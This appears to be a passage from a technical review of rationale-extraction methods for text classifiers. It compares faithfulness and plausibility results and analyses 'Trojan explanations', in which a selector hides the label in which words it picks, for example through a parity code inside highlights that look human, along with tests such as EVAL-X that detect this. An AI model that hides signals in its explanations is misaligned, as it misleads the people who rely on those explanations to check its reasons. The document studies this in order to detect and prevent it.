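| e-SNLI | 0.308 / 0.414 | 0.311 / 0.371 | 0.330 / 0.383 | 0.335 / 0.346 |
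| Average | 0.188 / 0.298 | 0.157 / 0.315 | 0.386 / 0.178 | 0.273 / 0.243 |

With ordinary classifiers, highlights from extractors trained on human highlights scored about as well as gradients on SST and e-SNLI, and worse on the other three datasets. DLM-P had the lowest average faithfulness of the systems that learned from human highlights. On film reviews, removing the words its extractor chose lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.024, although their token F1 against human highlights was 89.5.

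Chan and colleagues also used a crude version of the gradients in this comparison, evaluating them at three points between the blank input and the text to save computing time. With 50 points on SST, comprehensiveness rose from 0.119 to 0.265 and sufficiency improved from 0.258 to 0.199, for a classifier with the same accuracy. On SST, highlights from the human-trained extractor therefore score about the same as a rough estimate of what the classifier used, but much worse than a better estimate.

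### Training the classifier to fit the highlights

The fitted classifiers learn from extra losses modelled on the two faithfulness scores. Write CE(·) for the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the correct label, given some input. The losses are

L_suff = max(−m_s, CE(h ⊙ x) − CE(x)) + m_s

L_comp = max(−m_c, CE(x) − CE((1 − h) ⊙ x)) + m_c.

L_suff falls as the classifier does better on the highlight alone, relative to the full text. L_comp falls as the classifier does worse without the highlight. The margins m_s and m_c stop the losses from falling further once the difference is large enough. The full objective adds weighted versions of both losses to the classification loss and the highlight loss.

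The extractor ranks the words and the system takes the top few per cent. This selection step has no useful derivative, so the faithfulness losses can't train a separate extractor. In DLM-FP, the extractor learns only from the human highlights, and the classifier learns from the other losses. Chan and colleagues describe the extractor's highlights as indirectly optimised for faithfulness, but the faithfulness losses change only the classifier.

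DLM-P and DLM-FP differ by at most 1.2 points in token F1 on any dataset, so their highlights are about equally close to the human ones. But comprehensiveness on film reviews rises from 0.024 with DLM-P to 0.283 with DLM-FP, and sufficiency (lower is better) on MultiRC improves from 0.322 to 0.165. Task scores fall by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

Defenders of this training can argue that if a classifier comes to depend on the words people would cite, those words explain it more accurately, even though they would have misdescribed it before the training. But the classifier was trained on the same scores used to test it. It could have learned to rely on the highlighted words in full texts, or to react to cut-down texts in a particular way, as the wrapper built by Hsia and colleagues is designed to do.

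The scores also followed the losses closely in another experiment. Chan and colleagues used SST to train three versions of a system whose extractor and classifier share an encoder. All three learned from human highlights and had an AUPRC of about 83 out of 100.

| Faithfulness losses in training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| comprehensiveness only | 0.350 ± 0.048 | 0.310 ± 0.049 |
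| sufficiency only | 0.166 ± 0.003 | 0.152 ± 0.012 |
| both | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.113 ± 0.013 |

A developer could thus double this system's comprehensiveness by choosing a different loss, without making the highlights any more or less like human ones.

Chan and colleagues also ran the fitting procedure on SST with four sources of highlights that were not trained on human marks. The human highlights here are the annotators' own marks.

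| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.171 ± 0.040 | 0.327 ± 0.050 | 94.1 |
| human marks | 0.232 ± 0.088 | 0.249 ± 0.021 | 93.8 |
| words people left unmarked | 0.242 ± 0.010 | 0.357 ± 0.019 | 93.5 |
| gradients | 0.292 ± 0.051 | 0.171 ± 0.038 | 93.0 |

Gradients scored best on both measures. Chan and colleagues think this makes sense because gradients use information from inside the classifier, which the other sources lack. Human highlights scored between gradients and random words. The order is fairly clear for sufficiency, but the comprehensiveness ranges overlap, and three seeds on one dataset of single sentences aren't enough to separate them. Accuracy hardly varied, so a classifier can adapt to very different highlights and still do the task.

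The results for random and unmarked words show how much fitting the classifier contributes to the scores. Random words scored higher on comprehensiveness with a fitted classifier (0.171) than three-point gradients did with an ordinary one (0.119). Words that people left unmarked scored slightly higher than words they marked. One possible reason is that L_comp rewards a classifier for losing confidence whenever a text looks incomplete, whichever words are missing. But random and unmarked words both scored poorly on sufficiency.

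### Are plausibility and faithfulness complementary?

In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, Chan and colleagues conclude: "Faithfulness and plausibility are complementary objectives!" The evidence is that, among systems trained on human highlights, those also trained for faithfulness had the best composite score.

The composite score is the average of three components: faithfulness, agreement with human marks, and task performance. Each measure is first rescaled so that the worst method in the study gets 0 and the best gets 1. On film reviews, DLM-FP has components of 0.326, 0.991 and 0.913, for a composite of 0.744. AA-F, which used gradients and no human highlights, has 0.744, 0.189 and 0.870, for a composite of 0.601. AA-F scores much higher on faithfulness, but its composite is lower because its highlights don't resemble human ones.

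The results support the narrower claim that one system can have high overlap with human marks, nearly full accuracy and moderate faithfulness scores. If plausibility and faithfulness were complementary in a stronger sense, adding human highlights should improve faithfulness. DLM-FP scores slightly better than AA-F on SST and e-SNLI, but AA-F scores much better on film reviews and MultiRC, which have much longer texts. On MultiRC, AA-F's comprehensiveness is 0.505, compared with 0.135 for DLM-FP.

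AA-F and DLM-FP also differ in their extractors, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training on human highlights. Chan and colleagues therefore added the highlight loss to AA-F. Average comprehensiveness barely changed (0.386 to 0.401), and average sufficiency got somewhat worse (0.178 to 0.218). But token F1 changed by less than four points on every dataset, because gradients have no parameters of their own that could learn to imitate human highlights. The experiment therefore can't show how more plausible highlights would have affected faithfulness.

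None of this transfers directly to select-then-predict models. A classifier that reads every word can depend on human-like words to varying degrees, and the fitting losses are meant to increase that dependence. A select-then-predict architecture imposes that dependence from the start. The UNIREX losses don't address the separate question of whether the selector determined the label before choosing the words.

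A further result suggests that the fitted scores may reveal little about a classifier's reasons. Chan and colleagues applied DLM-FP, trained on film sentences, to forum posts labelled for hate speech. It failed at the task, with an F1 of 10.4 out of 100, yet its comprehensiveness (0.167) and sufficiency (0.115) were better than those of an ordinary classifier with gradients. They conclude that faithfulness can carry over to new tasks, which is reasonable if faithfulness means that the extractor's choices match the classifier's sensitivities. But the result also means that a classifier can have good faithfulness scores even when it cannot identify hate speech.

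### Letting the extractor learn from the faithfulness losses

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, removed one limit of the earlier design by estimating a gradient for the step that picks the top words. They estimate it by comparing the selections that result from slightly different scores. The extractor can then learn from the faithfulness losses as well as the human highlights. They trained the system for agreement with the highlights only, for faithfulness only, and for both.

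| Dataset | Trained for | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | human highlights | 0.183 | 0.210 | 69.9 | 61.4 |
| CoS-E | faithfulness | 0.280 | 0.000 | 38.4 | 63.2 |
| CoS-E | both | 0.121 | 0.149 | 68.8 | 64.2 |
| e-SNLI | human highlights | 0.313 | 0.177 | 79.1 | 87.8 |
| e-SNLI | faithfulness | 0.305 | 0.000 | 44.4 | 90.7 |
| e-SNLI | both | 0.309 | 0.040 | 81.3 | 91.1 |

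Comparing "faithfulness" with "both" is more informative than comparing AA-F with DLM-FP, because "both" adds human highlights but keeps the same kind of extractor. On e-SNLI, token F1 almost doubled, comprehensiveness stayed the same and sufficiency worsened a little. Faithfulness suffered much more on CoS-E, where comprehensiveness fell by more than half and sufficiency worsened by 0.149. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also varied the weights of the losses on CoS-E and found a "slight reverse correlation" between plausibility and faithfulness.

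On CoS-E, however, adding the faithfulness losses to a system trained on human highlights lowered its comprehensiveness from 0.183 to 0.121, even though one of those losses is meant to raise it. The table does not include variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether REFER is a select-then-predict model. The introduction describes a model that predicts from the selected words, but the formula for the classification loss gives the classifier the full text. The sufficiency scores of exactly zero would be odd for a classifier that reads the full text, but the nonzero scores in the other rows fit the formula better. REFER takes its figures for the other systems in its comparison, including FRESH+P and A2R+P, from UNIREX, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

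Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also compared the system's highlights for correct and incorrect predictions. Token F1 was 0.80 when the prediction was right and 0.70 when it was wrong, so highlights for wrong predictions were still fairly similar to human ones. Sufficiency was worse for wrong predictions, at 0.157 compared with 0.049 for correct ones, and they infer that the classifier relied less on the highlighted words when it made mistakes. Comprehensiveness differed much less, at 0.331 for correct predictions and 0.306 for wrong ones, so the evidence for this is mixed. Still, the results suggest that human-like highlights may be least reliable when the prediction is wrong and a user most needs to know why.

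Training with the explanation losses made the classifier easier to explain, as measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but no more robust. HANS is a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that judge entailment by shared words or phrases, so accuracy on it should have risen if the extra training had given the classifier better reasons. Sufficiency on HANS improved from 0.305 to 0.071 and comprehensiveness from 0.272 to 0.320, but accuracy fell from 67.1 to 66.1 per cent. Accuracy on MNLI, a broader set of sentence pairs, also fell, from 74.7 to 74.1 per cent.

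Neither study found that an extractor needs human highlights for every training text. With highlights for only 0.5 per cent of the SST training sentences, the best UNIREX systems had an AUPRC of around 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 with highlights for all of them. REFER needed highlights for half the training texts to match the agreement it reached with all of them. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report that classification got worse as they added more highlighted texts, while faithfulness showed no clear trend.

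### Predicting from supervised sentences

*Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) again covers models whose predictor receives only the selected text, in this case whole sentences. It compares a supervised model with an unsupervised one by Paranjape and colleagues (2020), which is trained to keep information about the label while selecting a fixed share of the text. It also tests a classifier that reads the full text.

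Their own method needs human highlights for only 10 per cent of the training texts. These highlights are used to train a second model to classify whether a sentence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The second model then marks sentences in the remaining texts, and the selector learns from these marks. For example, if a claim is labelled as supported, the selector learns to pick the sentences that the second model classifies as supporting it. Like most human annotators, the second model has access to the correct label when it marks the training texts.

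Each cell in the table shows accuracy, followed by F1 for agreement with the sentences people highlighted. Both scores are out of 100 and averaged over three seeds.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 93.0 / none | 76.0 / none | 65.8 / none |
| Unsupervised | 85.9 / 38.9 | 64.1 / 23.1 | 64.0 / 10.3 |
| Unsupervised method with 25% of highlights added | 85.1 / 38.4 | 67.6 / 52.7 | 58.6 / 11.4 |
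| Second model trained on 10% of highlights | 93.7 / 80.1 | 72.5 / 56.4 | 67.4 / 29.6 |
| All human highlights | 90.1 / 83.4 | 74.3 / 64.1 | 72.4 / 76.0 |

Full supervision improved accuracy over the unsupervised model by 4.2 points on FEVER, 10.2 on MultiRC and 8.4 on BoolQ. On BoolQ the supervised model also beat the classifier that read the full text. A predictor can therefore do well on sentences that people would choose, and sometimes does better without the rest of the text.

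The size of the gain depends on a weak baseline. Paranjape and colleagues originally reported an agreement of 63.9 on FEVER for their method with 25 per cent of the highlights. When Yeo and colleagues ran it, they got an agreement of 38.4 and a classification F1 of 85.1, compared with the original 88.8. They report both sets of figures. A stronger unsupervised model would probably have narrowed the gap.

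They left out sufficiency because they assumed that models of this type are faithful by design. That assumption needs support here because the selector and predictor share an encoder that first reads the whole text. The usual guarantee of faithfulness applies only if the model then encodes the selected sentences again on their own. The predictor's formula suggests that it does, but the description of the shared encoder leaves some doubt.

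### Why the results differ

More recent work with human highlights mostly uses other designs. Kamp and colleagues trained full-text classifiers to attend to highlighted words, and Metzner and colleagues used highlighted passages as additional training examples. Neither approach has a selector that controls what the predictor receives, so the results can't resolve the disagreements among the studies above.

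In those studies, an extractor trained on human highlights reproduces them much better than one trained without them. The main exception is the 2016 method, which showed no gain on the two datasets with the longest texts and a small loss on film reviews. The accuracy results differ more. Yeo and colleagues found clear gains, DeYoung and colleagues found almost no change, and Chan and colleagues found large losses for FRESH on two datasets. The unsupervised baseline explains much of this difference. Without human highlights, FRESH already had useful highlights from a trained classifier, so its accuracy had further to fall than that of the weak unsupervised model Yeo and colleagues ran. Failed training probably accounts for the largest losses.

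The disagreement about faithfulness has more to do with how each system connects the classifier to the highlight. When the classifier reads the full text and is trained separately, as in DLM-P, human-like highlights have low faithfulness. When it is trained to fit the highlights, their faithfulness scores improve. When it receives only the highlights, their sufficiency is perfect by definition. The same human-trained extractor can be used in all three settings, so a faithfulness score reflects this connection at least as much as the effect of human highlights.

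Among the comparisons of select-then-predict models, the one using A2R comes closest to changing only the supervision. A2R's comprehensiveness was almost the same with and without human highlights on SST and film reviews, and higher with them on e-SNLI. The SST and film review results suggest that the highlights had no effect on faithfulness. The e-SNLI result is weaker evidence because one task score is suspect and the predictor had barely learned the task without highlights.

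## How the choice of words can carry the label

A select-then-predict model can have a perfect sufficiency score and agree closely with human highlights even if the meaning of the selected words does not affect its prediction. The predictor receives both the words and their positions, so the selector can encode the label in the positions it selects.

### A message in the mask

Jacovi and Goldberg describe how such a model would work:

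1. The selector classifies the full text.
2. It picks positions that stand for the resulting label, for example near the start of the text for "negative" and near the end for "positive".
3. The predictor recovers the mask from the arrangement of words and blanks, and returns the label that goes with it.

This is label encoding. The third step works because the blanks show which tokens the selector left out. If an implementation deletes those tokens and closes the gaps, the predictor loses the positions of the remaining words but still receives the words and their number.

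*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) gives a minimal example in which the selector picks the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other. These one-word highlights meet the usual requirements because they are as short as possible, have no gaps and let the predictor recover the label perfectly, but they don't explain why the text has that label.

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for any highlight that carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect. They list three kinds:

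- **Highlight signal.** The mask alone gives the label, and the predictor needs nothing from the text.
- **Arbitrary token mapping.** The label depends on the selected tokens through a rule that makes no sense to a reader, such as commas for one class and full stops for another, or the number of capital letters.
- **The default class.** The selector passes on evidence for every class but one, and the predictor returns the remaining class when no evidence arrives.

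The default class can be harmless, as in WikiAttack, where an empty highlight reasonably means that a Wikipedia comment is not a personal attack. Whether a highlight is a Trojan depends on what its readers expect, and Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this makes Trojans hard to define and impossible to list completely. The ordinary definition of a faithful highlight doesn't exclude Trojans, because the highlighted text is still the predictor's only input.

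Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, offer a definition that does not depend on readers. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | selected words) = p(y | selected words, and the fact that this selector chose exactly these).

Liu and colleagues compare these two probabilities in their account of selection. Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate the definition with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a label that is their sum.

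| Features | Label | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1, blank |
| 0, 1 | 1 | blank, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | blank, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | blank, blank |

Without leakage, the predictor would need to receive both features to give the right label every time. Here it receives at most one and is still always right. A 1 in the first position should leave the label equally likely to be 1 or 2, but this selector passes on the first feature only when both are 1, so the label must be 2. The predictor relies on both the feature's value and which feature was selected, so a reader who saw only "the first feature is 1" could not tell why the model answered 2.

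### Why joint training can favour a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that under certain conditions the best solution for a jointly trained model selects almost nothing. Write q for the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, and R for a penalty on the number of selected features. Training maximises the average of

log q(y | h ⊙ x) − λR(h).

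The lemma's main conditions are that the input determines the label without noise, the number of labels K does not exceed the number of features D, and R increases with every additional feature. Under these conditions, the optimal selector picks at most one feature from each input.

The proof counts masks. With at most j selected features, the number of different masks is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, j),

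where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. Setting j = 1 gives 1 + D masks, which is enough to assign a different one to each of the K labels. The fourteen-token film review has fifteen such masks, and a sentiment classifier needs only two. The selector can therefore classify the input itself and pass the answer on with one feature. Selecting more features would increase the penalty without improving a prediction that is already perfect.

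The lemma describes the optimum, which ordinary training may never reach, and it limits only the number of features. If every text contained one word that determined its label, a selector that picked that word would do just as well without any code. But if no single word is enough, the optimal solution has to convey part of the label through the choice of position. A length penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is what makes the short code preferable.

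An experiment with handwritten digits came close to this optimum. The images have 784 pixels and ten possible labels. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, a joint method with a fixed limit on the number of selected features, and allowed it one pixel per image. It classified 96.0 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8 per cent for a classifier that received every pixel. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that reliably, so the label must have come from the pixel's position. EVAL-X, an evaluator trained without the selector, classified 11.4 per cent correctly from the same pixels, which is about the accuracy of guessing.

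The one-pixel limit makes this an extreme case. Jethani and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels and kept the smallest that lowered accuracy by no more than five points. A selector that keeps a fifth of a review can include more real evidence. But another joint method in the experiment had no fixed limit and still selected few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, which resembles the default-class Trojan.

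Such codes are still possible when labels are noisy. In a further lemma, each mask represents a set of class probabilities instead of one class. A text of 100 tokens has 5,051 masks with two tokens or fewer, so a selector could in principle signal thousands of confidence levels without the predictor using any of the words.

### Leaving out the feature that decides

The second main result of Jethani and colleagues concerns features that determine which other features matter. In their example, a patient with chest pain is tested for troponin, a marker of heart injury. If the level is abnormal, heart imaging should inform the estimate of the patient's risk of death. A normal level suggests a cause outside the heart, so a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could give the predictor the heart imaging when troponin is abnormal and the chest X-ray when it is normal. The predictor could then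 infer the troponin result from which of the two it received, even though the explanation would not include troponin.

The lemma applies when the data follow a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. The predictor can identify the branch from the set it receives, so it predicts just as well if the selector drops the feature that determined the branch. Since R penalizes every selected feature, the best solution drops that one. The dominant selector that leaves out "Iran" works in much the same way.

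To test this, Jethani and colleagues generated three datasets with eleven random features. In the first, the label depended on features 1 and 2 if feature 11 was negative, and on features 3 to 6 otherwise. Feature 11 therefore helped determine every label, but three jointly trained methods selected it for only 24.3 to 61.5 per cent of examples. According to the lemma, they would never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the selections that did occur to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a limit on the number of features that allowed an unnecessary one.

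For two of the three methods, at most 3.1 per cent of the selected features were irrelevant, so checking only those features would have revealed very little wrong with the explanations. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the result to labels that depend only on whether a feature is above or below a threshold, and reports that L2X and a second joint method, INVASE, can still leak information in this setting.

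### Predicting the decision from the mask alone

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for label encoding in trained text models. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict a model's decision from the mask that model had produced, without seeing any words. The table shows the network's accuracy for Lei and colleagues' 2016 method, for the later method that weights each word between 0 and 1, and for FRESH. All figures are percentages, and "none" means the network failed to train or no figure exists.

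| Dataset | Labels | Uniform guessing | 2016 method | Weighted method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 50.0 | 69.11 | none | 54.23 |
| Elec product reviews | 2 | 50.0 | 60.75 | none | 58.38 |
| Evidence Inference | 3 | 33.33 | 33.45 | none | 38.88 |
| AG News topics | 4 | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups topics | 20 | 5.0 | none | 9.45 | 11.11 |

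A second probe tested for arbitrary token mappings. Its input was ten measurements of each highlight, including its length and the number of commas, full stops, dashes and capital letters. For comparison, Jacovi and Goldberg also trained the probe on the same ten measurements of the full text.

| Dataset | Counts from full text | 2016 method | Weighted method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 51.22 | 57.83 | none | 52.46 |
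| Elec | 56.41 | 60.4 | none | 57.7 |
| AG News | 41.39 | 46.83 | 47.69 | 43.29 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 8.91 | none | 9.66 | 12.53 |

If a probe beats a suitable baseline on new texts, the mask contains information about the model's decision, but the predictor may not have used it. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge this, and conclude only that nothing guarantees the predictor doesn't use the information.

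The mask can also be related to the label when the selector has not learned a code. If reviewers tend to put praise at the start of a review and complaints at the end, a selector that simply finds the evidence will produce different masks for the two labels. Results from FRESH suggest that this happens. Its selector is not trained on the predictor's errors, so training does not reward it for encoding the label in the mask, yet the mask probe scored above uniform guessing on all six datasets. The probe scored higher on the 2016 method's masks than on FRESH's for four of the five datasets with figures for both, which is consistent with joint training having an additional effect.

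Uniform guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If a model labels 54 per cent of reviews positive, a probe that always answers "positive" is right 54 per cent of the time, close to the FRESH result on IMDB. A mask can also reveal the length of the text, because it has one digit per token. On AG News, counts from the full text predicted decisions with 41.39 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the 41.4 per cent from the 2016 method's masks, so the right baseline there is probably well above 25 per cent. The 2016 method's IMDB result is harder to dismiss, because counts from the full reviews, including their length, reached only 51.22 per cent.

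Even on IMDB, the mask need not account for most of the decision. If the predictor had used only the mask, an ideal probe would have predicted every decision correctly. For evenly split decisions, an accuracy of 69.11 per cent means that the mask carries at least 0.11 of the one bit needed to identify the label. For FRESH, the minimum is 0.005. The true amounts could be larger, because a probe finds only the patterns it can learn. For the same reason, a probe that scored at chance would not rule out a code.

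Yu and colleagues studied the problem by looking at the words a selector leaves out. They gave a selector for beer reviews an extra input, the label predicted by a full-text classifier, and compared it with the 2016 method and with random selection. For each of the three, they also trained a separate classifier on the unselected words.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
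|---|---|---|
| random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| 2016 method | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| given the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |

The selector given the predicted label left out at least as much usable evidence as random selection, but the predictor scored 12.7 points higher with its highlights than with random ones. This could happen if the selector's choice of words acted as a code for the label. Repeated evidence could also explain part of the gain, since a selector can highlight one strong phrase and leave out several others. In one review that called a beer "really cloudy" and compared it to swamp water, this type of selector picked a full stop, "looks" and two occurrences of "no".

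### A code inside a human-like highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg don't describe any of the selectors they probed as trained on human highlights, and no other study discussed here reports a mask-only probe of a selector that was. The following argument about whether highlight supervision stops the choice of words from carrying the label is therefore an inference by this report's author.

Supervision does rule out the crudest codes, because a selector that always picked one word would miss most of what people marked and have a large highlight loss. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) trains supervised models on the sum of a task loss and a selection loss, and claims that human highlights can ease the problem of "shortcuts" in unsupervised training.

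A binary label is only one bit, so a highlight of normal length can encode it. Suppose a selector has learned to reproduce human highlights perfectly and also infers the label from the full text. It passes on an even number of tokens for "negative" and an odd number for "positive". The selector copies the human highlight exactly if it already has the right parity and adds one token otherwise.

| Inferred label | Tokens marked by the annotator | Tokens selected | Token F1 |
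|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| positive | 10 | 11 | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 |
| negative | 9 | 10 | 18/19 ≈ 0.95 |
| positive | 9 | 9 | 1 |

In the second row, the eleven selected tokens include all ten in the human highlight, so precision is 10/11, recall is 1, and token F1 is 20/21. The predictor gets the label by counting the tokens, without using their meaning. For a highlight of k tokens, the lower score is 2k/(2k + 1). That is about 0.99 for an ERASER film review of average length, where people marked roughly 73 tokens, and 0.89 for a four-token highlight in e-SNLI. Agreement among human annotators was lower than this.

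Jacovi and Goldberg say that Trojan explanations are implausible by default. The parity selector is a counterexample, since its highlights would look more like human highlights than those of any trained system reported in the previous section. The token it adds can be a different word each time, perhaps the one next to a marked phrase, so no single word would arouse suspicion.

Zheng and colleagues describe a related problem in training schemes that try to prevent codes by requiring the highlight to contain all the useful evidence. The selector could output all of that evidence along with a cue in the first one or two words, and the predictor could use only the cue. The extra evidence makes the problem harder to notice.

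### Who would learn the code?

Whether joint training would produce such a code depends on what the code costs and what it saves. Suppose the selector picks every token with a probability above 0.5. The extra highlight loss is then at least:

| Change to the human highlight | Extra highlight loss |
|---|---|
| drop nine of ten clearly marked tokens | 9 × 0.69 ≈ 6.2 |
| add one token that annotators never mark | 0.69 |
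| add one token that annotators mark half the time | about 0.0002 |

The last figure comes from raising the token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, which barely affects the average loss. If the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 from the words alone, its classification loss is 0.22, and a reliable code could reduce this almost to zero. With equal weights on the two losses, a code that uses a token nobody would mark increases the total loss on average, assuming half the texts need the extra token. A code that uses borderline tokens adds almost nothing to the highlight loss, and annotators disagree often enough that most long texts should contain such tokens.

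Developers sometimes average the highlight loss over all tokens instead of summing it. In a review of 774 tokens, selecting even a word that nobody would mark then adds less than 0.001 to the loss. A larger weight on the highlight loss increases the penalty for selecting a clearly irrelevant word but does little to discourage selecting borderline ones.

There are also reasons to doubt that training would find the parity code. Both networks would have to learn it together, and parity is often hard for neural networks to learn from examples. One mistake in copying the human highlight would reverse the message. If training samples masks at random, as the 2016 method does, a token with a probability of 0.51 appears about half the time and can't carry a reliable signal. Making it appear 95 per cent of the time for one label and 5 per cent for the other would add about 0.83 to the selector's loss.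 A simpler code, such as including the final full stop only in positive reviews, would be much easier to learn and has the same token F1 as the parity code when it adds one token. The parity example shows that high overlap can't rule out a code, but it doesn't predict which code a model would use.

In a pipeline, training does not reward the selector for adding an eleventh token. If an odd number of marked tokens is equally common in positive and negative texts, counting them does not help the predictor.

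When the selector and predictor are trained separately, the selector isn't rewarded for inventing a code that signals the label through its choice of words. But if the human highlights already contain such a code, the selector can copy it and the predictor can learn which label it signals. FRESH carries a similar risk, because its predictor trains on words chosen with the help of a model that had already learned the labels.

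### Labels in the human marks

The e-SNLI highlights strongly indicate the label, which is how the first sentence, the premise, relates to the second, the hypothesis. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* describes the different rules annotators had to follow for each label.

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | at least one word | optional, but encouraged |
| contradiction | at least one word | at least one word |
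| neutral | no words allowed | at least one word |

According to *e-SNLI*, the ban on marking the premise in neutral pairs was meant to emphasise the asymmetry between the two sentences and to stop annotators from confusing them. The highlighting rules also helped to filter out incorrect explanations.

As a side effect, the mask identifies every neutral pair. If the premise has no marks, the label is neutral, and if it has any, the label is something else. Marks in the premise alone can only mean entailment. Suppose the three labels are equally common. A program that never sees a word can identify all the neutral pairs and guess between the other two labels for the rest, which gives an accuracy of at least

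1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3,

twice what uniform guessing would achieve. If annotators marked only the premise in a share s of the entailment pairs, the program could reach (2 + s)/3 by answering "contradiction" whenever both sentences have marks. The figure of two-thirds is the author's inference from the rules. None of the studies discussed here measures how well the human masks alone predict the label.

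A selector trained on these highlights has to determine whether a pair is neutral before it can choose words correctly. For example, the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is repairing a truck" form a neutral pair, so an annotator might mark "repairing" but must mark nothing in the premise. If the premise is changed to "A man is fixing a truck", the label becomes entailment, and the annotator has to mark something in the premise.

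This pair also shows that a selector that followed the rules perfectly would leak information in the sense of Oosterhuis and colleagues. They prove that a selector avoids all leakage only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. Here, the rules allow selecting "repairing" alone with the first premise but forbid it with the second, although the word is the same. A selector that picks the strongest criticism in a review will usually violate this condition too, because it has to compare that criticism with words it leaves out. A violation therefore shows that the selection can carry hidden information, but that information may not be enough to determine the label.

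To use the e-SNLI signal, a predictor must be able to tell which sentence each selected word came from. If it can, training on human highlights will teach it that an unmarked premise means "neutral". Carton and colleagues saw a gain on e-SNLI when they trained a classifier on highlights, and the classifier may have learned this rule as well as getting used to shortened input. A probe that received the masks without the words would help to separate the two explanations.

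Researchers already run a comparable check on explanations written in sentences, testing whether a model can predict the label from the explanation alone. *RORA* (2024), which presents a method for evaluating such explanations, describes how one can score highly just by restating the label, and cites earlier work that uses this test.

The signal should be much weaker in other datasets. In MultiRC, a question's true and false answers share one mask, so the mask can't distinguish between them. Film-review annotators had no rule about positions, but they knew the label, and that can give a highlight more information about the label than the full text has.

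Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that any explanation method with access to the true label can convey it through the choice of words. In their proof, the method only has to omit contrary evidence and needs no prearranged code. In one of their examples, a hospital note gives a 55 per cent chance that a patient will be readmitted. If the explanation leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80 per cent.

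Annotators who know the label are in the same position as such a method. Suppose that 60 per cent of the reviews with a certain mixture of praise and criticism are positive, and that annotators mark only the praise in the positive reviews and only the criticism in the negative ones. The best possible classifier of the full reviews would have an average loss of 0.67. A predictor trained on the human highlights could reduce its loss to zero, because the highlights reveal the label. At test time the selector does not have the true label. If it infers that these reviews are probably positive, it will select the praise every time, and the predictor will be almost certain that they are all positive, although 40 per cent are negative.

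## Testing for label information in the selection and preventing it

A mask-only probe can show that a model's masks are related to its decisions, but not that the predictor depends on that relation. EVAL-X, a test that Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, comes closer to showing this dependence. It gives the selected words to a second predictor that has never received a mask from the selector. This predictor should score about as well as the first if the words themselves support the label, but much worse if the choice of words encoded the label.

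### An evaluator trained on random masks

EVAL-X trains the second predictor, q, to maximise the average over texts and random masks of

log q(y | r ⊙ x).

The mask r keeps each token with probability ½, regardless of the text or its label. The fourteen-token film review has 16,384 possible masks, and a positive review of the same length is equally likely to get any of them. A mask that keeps only the first word therefore carries no information about the label, and the evaluator can improve only by learning how the visible words relate to the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that the ideal evaluator outputs p(y | selected words), which is one side of the equation that Oosterhuis and colleagues later used to define label leakage.

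A new evaluator could be trained on the selected words, as an earlier test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") does with masked inputs. It would learn the other side of the equation, the probability of the label given the words and the fact that this selector chose them, so it could learn the code too. For example, an evaluator trained on the single pixels that L2X picks from images of digits could learn which positions stand for which digit and match L2X's own accuracy of 96 per cent.

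The table shows percentage accuracy on the digits. BASE-X is a jointly trained control that uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X, which is described below.

| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Jethani and colleagues also used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A classifier given the whole image was 78.0 per cent accurate. L2X scored 75.0 per cent with its own predictor and 54.0 with the evaluator, and BASE-X scored 74.3 and 51.7. With 300 test images, neither evaluator score is clearly better than guessing.

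Omitted features are harder to detect. In three synthetic datasets, feature 11 determined which other features mattered. The jointly trained methods often failed to select it, yet their accuracy fell by at most 4.5 points under EVAL-X. On the first dataset, L2X usually omitted feature 11, but EVAL-X was slightly more accurate than L2X's own predictor (68.4 per cent against 67.1). A dominant selector could pass the test in the same way.

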